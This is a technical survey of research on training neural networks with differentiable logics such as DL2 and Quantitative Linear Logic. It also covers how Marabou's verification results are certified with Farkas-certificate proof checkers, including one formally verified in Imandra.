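Theory alone could not show which logic trains networks best. *Comparing differentiable logics for learning with logical constraints*, by Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2024) at Maynooth University in Ireland, tested DL2 against several fuzzy logics. In 2023, they had first applied the constraints only to images in the training set, which contained few violations for the logics to correct. In the new version, which a journal published in 2025, they searched for violations around each image. They also balanced the two parts of the loss automatically, because a hand-tuned weight had put some logics at a disadvantage. Training with the logics improved constraint satisfaction in tests but did not produce strong formal guarantees.

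The Maynooth study is also evidence that researchers outside the group were using its theory. Flinkow and colleagues based their notation on the 2023 framework and adapted its rule for comparisons, giving x ≤ y the truth value 1 − max(x − y, 0)/(|x| + |y|). Under this rule, "21 ≤ 20" and "21,000 ≤ 20,000" both have a truth value of about 0.976, whereas DL2 gives them penalties of 1 and 1,000.

Thomas Flinkow of Maynooth later joined Colin Kessler, Komendantskaya and Casadio for the 2025 case study on gliding drones. The drones are a few centimetres in size and modelled on a winged seed, and their neural controllers must follow a target path. Robust training improved the controllers, but limitations in both Vehicle and the verifier CORA kept the guarantees narrow. Flinkow and his Maynooth colleague Rosemary Monahan then ran the QLL experiments with Komendantskaya and Matteo Capucci. *Adequate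 Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic* (Capucci, Atkey and colleagues, 2026) also cites *Specification is All You Need*, an invited conference paper by Komendantskaya with Flinkow, Kessler and others. The 2024 study came before these collaborations, so it counts as outside uptake.

### Testing Quantitative Linear Logic

QLL came out of the group's ARIA project. It builds on Jean-Yves Girard's 1987 linear logic, which treats assumptions as resources that a proof cannot freely copy or discard. This suits numerical scores, since counting a requirement twice usually changes the total. Capucci and his colleagues also wanted every connective to be an operation that machine learning already uses, such as the sum and the smooth maximum, which are both common in loss functions.

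Unlike DL2, QLL distinguishes a requirement that barely holds from one that holds comfortably. DL2 scores both as 0, so a search that starts from an input satisfying the requirement has no gradient to follow. QLL might score them as −0.1 and −3, which lets the search move toward inputs where the requirement is closer to failing.

Flinkow and colleagues compared QLL with DL2, STL and four fuzzy logics on three sets of 28 × 28 images: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and 340 photographs of dice. They trained small networks with two convolutional layers, using five random seeds for each configuration and the same training settings for every logic. They then ran Marabou through Vehicle on a random sample of test images, with a limit of 30 seconds per query. Each cell below shows the percentage of images for which Marabou proved the property, as a mean and standard deviation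 over the five runs. They set the parameters of both STL and QLL to 5.

| Property and dataset | DL2 | STL | QLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification robustness, digits | 10.4 ± 21.6 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 46.0 ± 23.2 |
| Classification robustness, clothing | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 23.2 ± 9.6 |
| Strong classification robustness, digits | 24.2 ± 10.3 | 93.4 ± 9.4 | 93.4 ± 9.4 |
| Strong classification robustness, clothing | 15.2 ± 9.3 | 99.0 ± 1.0 | 99.0 ± 1.0 |
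| Clothes not confused with footwear | 31.0 ± 19.0 | 25.8 ± 11.9 | 87.2 ± 12.3 |
| Dice: never both of two opposite faces | 13.5 ± 16.2 | 73.5 ± 19.0 | 69.7 ± 17.4 |
| Dice: exactly one of two opposite faces | 3.2 ± 3.0 | 10.6 ± 9.1 | 14.7 ± 10.3 |

QLL's clearest successes are in classification robustness and in separating clothes from footwear. On the digits, the fuzzy logics and ordinary training all scored 0%. QLL's result varied widely between seeds, so it is more certain that QLL outperformed DL2 than by how much. Its result varied less when Marabou checked a region half as wide, where QLL reached 88.2 ± 2.7% and DL2 38.6 ± 40.9%. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 97.6% with ordinary training to 96.1% with QLL.

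The tables in Flinkow and colleagues' paper do not support their claim that QLL did substantially better on every constraint. QLL and STL tie exactly on strong classification robustness, as expected, because that property is a single comparison with no "and" or "or", and the two logics treat comparisons identically. Its threshold applies to raw scores rather than probabilities, so the high percentages do not mean that the correct class always scores highest. On the dice, STL did slightly better on the "never both" rule at the setting shown. With each logic at its best setting, the two were almost level, at 82.9% for QLL and 82.4% for STL. The "exactly one" results are too close to separate the two logics, given only 68 test images.

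The paper gives two figures for clothes and footwear, 97.4% in its introduction and 87.2% in its main table. The full results show that they come from different settings, p = 1 and p = 5. With either figure, QLL clearly outperforms DL2, which would have reached only 67.6% even if all its timed-out queries had succeeded.

These experiments also help explain why good test results had not led to proofs. On the digits, networks trained with Gödel logic withstood 94.7% of attacks when the attacker also used Gödel logic to guide the search. When the attacker used QLL, the same networks withstood only 0.3%, and Marabou proved nothing. The original attack had failed largely because Gödel logic guided its search poorly. For networks trained with QLL, the gap between testing (67.7%) and proof (46.0%) was smaller.

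It is less clear which feature of QLL explains its performance. Flinkow and colleagues see the weak results of fuzzy logics as support for shadow-lifting, but product logic is shadow-lifting and also scored 0% on the digits. DL2 did poorly on strong classification robustness, which does not involve "and", and this suggests that scores below zero matter a great deal. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot fully separate these effects or explain QLL's results. They describe the experiments as purely demonstrative, because the networks, datasets and constraints are far simpler than those in real applications.

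### What the loss value means

A low loss is useful only if it indicates something about the specification. For DL2, Fischer and colleagues proved that a formula holds if and only if its loss is 0. Capucci and colleagues object that training almost never reaches exactly 0, so the theorem gives no information about the values that occur in practice.

Their own adequacy theorem gives every value a logical meaning. In QLL a proof has a numerical strength, where ordinary logic would only call it valid or invalid. The network's outputs at a particular input serve as axioms, each with its own strength, and the proof rules combine them. The provability of a formula is the greatest strength that its proofs can reach or approach. Capucci and colleagues proved that

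provability = e^(−loss)

In the earlier example, a loss of 1.31 corresponds to a provability of 0.27. Reducing the loss always raises provability, which gives a logical reason to minimise the loss. Smoothness has a drawback here too, because two requirements that are exactly met have a provability of only 0.5 at p = 1. This rises to 0.87 at p = 5 and approaches 1 as p grows.

The theorem concerns degrees of truth, so a good score does not always mean that the requirement holds in the ordinary sense. For example, QLL's "or" is a smooth minimum, −(1/p) · log(e^(−pa) + e^(−pb)). If a network misses each of two alternatives by 0.5, the smooth score at p = 1 is about −0.19, which looks like success although neither alternative holds. The connectives regain their ordinary meaning only as p tends to infinity, when they become the exact maximum and minimum. Flinkow and colleagues list the lack of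 a proven bound between the training loss and the yes-or-no property among their main limitations.

The theorem also covers only formulas without true quantifiers. A "for all" over ten classes is allowed because it is shorthand for a long "and". But robustness is a claim about infinitely many images, and the theorem applies to one input at a time. Training replaces the quantifier with a search for bad inputs, which can miss some. Capucci and colleagues plan to add quantifiers by treating them as a kind of average over the possible inputs. Janis Bailitis, with Affeldt, Bruni, Komendantskaya and others, has begun to formalise QLL in Rocq.

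## Checking a verifier's answers with Marabou and Imandra

The percentages in the QLL experiments are the shares of images for which Marabou reported that no counterexample exists. Those reports are only as reliable as Marabou, a large program written for speed. Omri Isac, Guy Katz and their colleagues therefore modified Marabou to produce evidence for its "safe" verdicts and wrote a proof checker, a small program that tests this evidence independently. Remi Desmartin, Komendantskaya's doctoral student, then worked with Isac and others to rebuild the checker in the theorem prover Imandra and prove its main algorithm correct.

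### Why a "safe" verdict needs evidence

When Marabou reports a counterexample, anyone can run the network on that input and check whether the output is bad. A report that no counterexample exists covers infinitely many inputs, so nobody can test it this way. A bug might have made Marabou skip a case. Verifiers also compute with floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits, so small rounding errors can build up over a long search. In 2021 Dániel Zombori and colleagues showed how an attacker could exploit such weaknesses to fool a complete verifier.

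Proving Marabou itself correct would be close to infeasible. Developers of general logic solvers had the same problem and solved it by making the solver output a certificate with each answer. Users then need to trust only the program that checks the certificate. That program can be much simpler because it only has to check a proof, not find one.

### From case splits to certificates

Marabou splits cases on ReLU units, the neurons that compute max(x, 0). It first checks whether the linear constraints alone, without this ReLU rule, have a solution. If it finds one that breaks the rule for some unit, it can split the problem in two. In the "on" case, the unit's input is at least 0 and its output equals its input. In the "off" case, the input is at most 0 and the output is 0. Repeated splits form a tree, and the network is safe if the linear constraints contradict one another at every leaf,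 where the splitting stops.

The Farkas lemma, a classic result about linear inequalities, provides a short proof of each contradiction. If a set of linear inequalities has no solution, some choice of non-negative multipliers makes them add up to an impossible statement. The list of multipliers is a Farkas certificate. Take these three constraints:

- x + y ≤ 1
- −x ≤ −1
- −y ≤ −1

With a multiplier of 1 for each inequality, the left-hand sides cancel and the sum is 0 ≤ −1, which is false, so no values of x and y can satisfy all three. Checking the multipliers takes only multiplication and addition, even though finding them may take a long search.

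*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two ReLU units. The first computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The second multiplies that result by −2 and applies ReLU to give the output y. If x₁ lies between 2 and 3 and x₂ between −1 and 1, y cannot lie between 0.25 and 0.5. The proof makes two case splits, and all three resulting leaves are contradictory.

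| Leaf | Constraint from the split | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| First unit off | x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 | x₁ − x₂ is at least 2 − 1 = 1 |
| First on, second off | y = 0 | y is at least 0.25 |
| Both on | −2(x₁ − x₂) ≥ 0 | −2(x₁ − x₂) is at most −2 |

The checker walks through this tree from the top. At each split, it confirms that the two branches are the "on" and "off" cases of a ReLU unit that occurs in the query, and updates the bounds for each branch. At a leaf, it uses the multipliers to combine the network's equations into one sum, which must equal zero. It then replaces each variable with its upper or lower bound, whichever makes the sum larger. If this largest value is negative, the leaf is contradictory.

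Any multipliers that pass an exact check are a valid proof, no matter how Marabou found them. Rounding errors may make a certificate fail the check.

The tree can still be enormous, and this is probably unavoidable. A method that gave a short proof for every safe network would show that NP = coNP, which is an open question in complexity theory.

### Proof production in Marabou

Isac and Katz developed the method with Clark Barrett of Stanford and Min Zhang of East China Normal University. They knew of no other network verifier that could produce such proofs. Marabou avoids many splits by tightening the bounds on its variables, often thousands of times in one run. The main difficulty was that storing a proof of every step would use too much memory. Their method instead keeps one list of multipliers for each variable's current upper bound and one for its lower bound, and updates the lists as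 the bounds change.

Some tightenings follow from the ReLU rule instead of the linear equations. For example, if a unit's input is at most 0, its output must be 0. Marabou adds each of these steps to the tree as a lemma, with the rule applied and the multipliers for the starting bound.

Isac and colleagues tested the method on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft, with four properties for each. Marabou found 113 of the 180 queries safe and produced proofs with over 1.46 million leaves. Only 77 leaves failed the check, and 97 of the 113 proofs passed completely. The researchers gave the failed leaves to cvc5, a general logic solver with more reliable arithmetic. It confirmed that all 77 were contradictory, so Marabou's verdicts were right even though its certificates for those leaves were wrong.

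Producing the proofs added 5.7% to the running time on average, and checking them was usually much faster than solving the query. But the researchers had turned off some features that could not yet produce proofs, so the 5.7% probably leaves out the slowdown from doing without them. Marabou also simplified each query before proof production began, and the proof did not cover that step. *Marabou 2.0* (2024), whose 17 authors include Komendantskaya, Daggitt and Kokke, notes that proof production still worked with only some of Marabou's features.

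The first checker was written in C++ and used floating-point numbers, like Marabou. It was far simpler than the verifier, but nobody had proved it correct.

### Rebuilding the checker in Imandra

Imandra is also a programming language, based on a subset of OCaml. Programmers can therefore run a program and prove it correct in the same language, which avoids a mismatch between the code and a separate model of it. Imandra also computes with exact numbers of any length.

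Desmartin had already used Imandra to represent networks directly. In 2022 he published *CheckINN*, on verifying networks in Imandra, with Grant Passmore, Komendantskaya and Daggitt. A second paper that year, with Passmore and Komendantskaya, examined ways of representing matrices. Lists made proofs easier, while maps, which can skip zeros, ran faster. Desmartin met the same trade-off between ease of proof and speed in the checker, but this time he left the search to Marabou.

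Desmartin and Isac, who contributed equally, wrote *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) with Passmore, Katz, Komendantskaya and Kathrin Stark of Heriot-Watt. The paper presented a prototype that could check Marabou's proofs exactly, but the team had proved only some basic facts of linear algebra about the prototype. On ACAS Xu it was about 150 times slower than the C++ checker, although it finished every example within 40 minutes.

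Desmartin, Isac and the same four colleagues completed the central proof in 2025. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* proves that if the checker accepts a tree, the original query has no solution. The proof starts by showing that a leaf with a valid certificate has no solution. Putting a solution into the certificate's sum would give a value of at least zero, because every equation contributes zero and every satisfied inequality contributes zero or more. But a valid certificate makes the sum negative.

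A ReLU unit is either on or off, so any solution at a split must also be a solution in at least one of the branches. If neither branch has a solution, the query above them has none. Imandra then applies this argument at each split, from the leaves to the top of the tree.

The team needed only half of the Farkas lemma, that a valid certificate rules out a solution. Its proof took nearly 200 lines, including supporting lemmas. The other half is that every contradiction has a certificate. If Marabou failed to find one, the checker would reject a true result, but it would not accept a false one.

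### The price of exactness

Desmartin and colleagues tested the new checker on two sets of small networks, one for predicting vehicle collisions and one for steering a robot. They chose these sets because Marabou could solve many of the queries quickly. They reported the average time per query.

| | Vehicle collisions | Robot navigation |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU units | 137 | 32 |
| Proofs checked | 276 | 180 |
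| Marabou's solving time | 5.40 s | 5.62 s |
| C++ checking time | 0.003 s | 0.03 s |
| Imandra checking time | 24.64 s | 26.72 s |

The paper's reported slowdown of 4.56 to 4.76 times compares Imandra's checking time with the time Marabou takes to solve the query. Compared with the C++ checker, Imandra was roughly 8,000 times slower on the first set and 900 times slower on the second. A user who wants the stronger guarantee waits five to six times as long as for Marabou's answer alone. The researchers mainly blame exact arithmetic and the use of lists, and expect better data structures to help. They left out 50 proofs of 5 MB or more, so the results give little evidence about large proofs.

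Both checkers accepted all 456 proofs. In 2023 the team had hoped to find proofs that the C++ checker got wrong because of rounding and the exact Imandra checker got right, but this test produced none. The Imandra checker's benefit is therefore its guarantee, and nobody has yet shown that it catches errors in practice.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The largest gap is that Desmartin and colleagues implemented the ReLU lemmas in Imandra but have not proved them sound. For their tests, they switched off the corresponding bound tightening in Marabou. Marabou can still produce proofs that the verified checker accepts without it, but needs the lemmas to handle larger networks.

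The theorem also takes a system of equations and ReLU rules as given, so it does not cover the steps that produce this system from a network file and a written property. If a program translated the network wrongly, the checker could correctly certify an answer to the wrong query. The team plans to extend the proof to these earlier steps, and eventually to specifications written in Vehicle.

Nor does the checker cover curved activation functions such as the sigmoid. Verifiers handle these with approximations, for which Marabou does not produce proofs.

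Finally, the checker's exact arithmetic does not eliminate the implementation gap. The certificate covers an ideal network that computes with real numbers, so rounding in the deployed network could push an output past a limit proved for the ideal one.

### Proof-carrying neuro-symbolic code

*Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (Komendantskaya, 2025) describes how the checker could fit into a larger system. George Necula coined the term "proof-carrying code" in the 1990s, and it now also covers languages in which people can write both a program and its proof. Komendantskaya extends the idea to neuro-symbolic programs, which combine a neural network with ordinary code. Such a program would carry proofs of all three statements that Vehicle splits a safety argument into.

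Her example is an automated car approaching a slower one that moves at constant speed. If the gap is closing at speed v and the car brakes at rate B, it needs a distance of v²/(2B) to stop closing. At 20 metres per second and a braking rate of 5 metres per second squared, that is 40 metres. The network must brake at a rate of at least B whenever the gap exceeds this distance. A verifier can check that requirement, but the proof that the cars never collide involves differential equations and needs a different tool.

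Komendantskaya names three challenges, and her group has partly addressed each. The first is connecting verifiers to theorem provers. Vehicle addresses this, though it does not yet support KeYmaera X, a prover she suggests for problems like the car. The second is providing certificates for verifiers' results. The group's work on this is the Imandra checker, which she calls the first certified proof checker for neural network verification. The third is compiling specifications into training objectives, which differentiable logics address.

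Vehicle's export to Imandra still treats the network's property as an axiom, even though Imandra already has a verified checker for Marabou's proofs. Connecting the export to the checker would replace trust in Marabou's search with a checked proof. Komendantskaya also wants certificates for newer verifiers that give probabilistic guarantees. These certificates would require proofs about probability as well as linear equations.

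### Later work on network proofs

Katz's team has continued to improve the proofs themselves. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) also builds on the proof-producing version of Marabou and addresses proof size. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) shrinks proofs by removing lemmas that Marabou learned but did not need. The method traces each contradiction back to the lemmas it used, then tests whether the contradiction would hold without some of them. For example, if the largest possible value of a sum is −2 and removing a lemma raises it by 0.5, the sum is still negative, so the proof does not need that lemma.

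Across six benchmarks, their best method made proofs 37–82% smaller and cut checking time by 30–88%, but verification took 7–20% longer on most of them. On safeNLP, the group's own benchmark, the average proof shrank from 55,067 certificates to 10,063, and checking time fell from 5.89 to 0.97 seconds. Smaller proofs also saved memory, so Marabou could prove 215 safeNLP queries safe instead of 196.

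These gains do not yet apply to the verified part of Desmartin's checker. The researchers measured checking time with Marabou's own C++ checker, and their method removes ReLU lemmas, which the verified check does not use. The method would help the Imandra version only once someone proves that the lemmas are sound. Isac is a lead author of both lines of work, so this is a continuing partnership, not independent adoption.

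Others have worked on similar designs. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes Farkas certificates made of exact fractions, which any solver could produce. A related paper, *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025), shows that the time needed to check a certificate grows in proportion to the number of non-zero entries in the constraints and the length of the fractions. It supports the design with a worked example and makes no claims about speed. The designs closely resemble Desmartin's checker, but Farkas certificates and exact arithmetic both predate it, so the resemblance is weak evidence of influence.

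*TorchLean* (2026) follows the same principle in Lean, another theorem prover. For the tightest bounds, it uses outside solvers as untrusted tools and passes their results to a small checker. Its developers are also rebuilding the methods of α,β-CROWN inside Lean, which is more ambitious than the Imandra work in that respect.

Writing such checkers may soon take less human effort. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes AI agents that build verified checkers for untrusted solvers, including SAT solvers, which decide whether a formula of true-or-false variables can be true. In one common proof format, each step lists the earlier facts it relies on, so the checker again doesn't need to search. Proving the remaining ReLU lemmas in Desmartin's checker could suit similar agents, because the lemmas are few and precisely stated.
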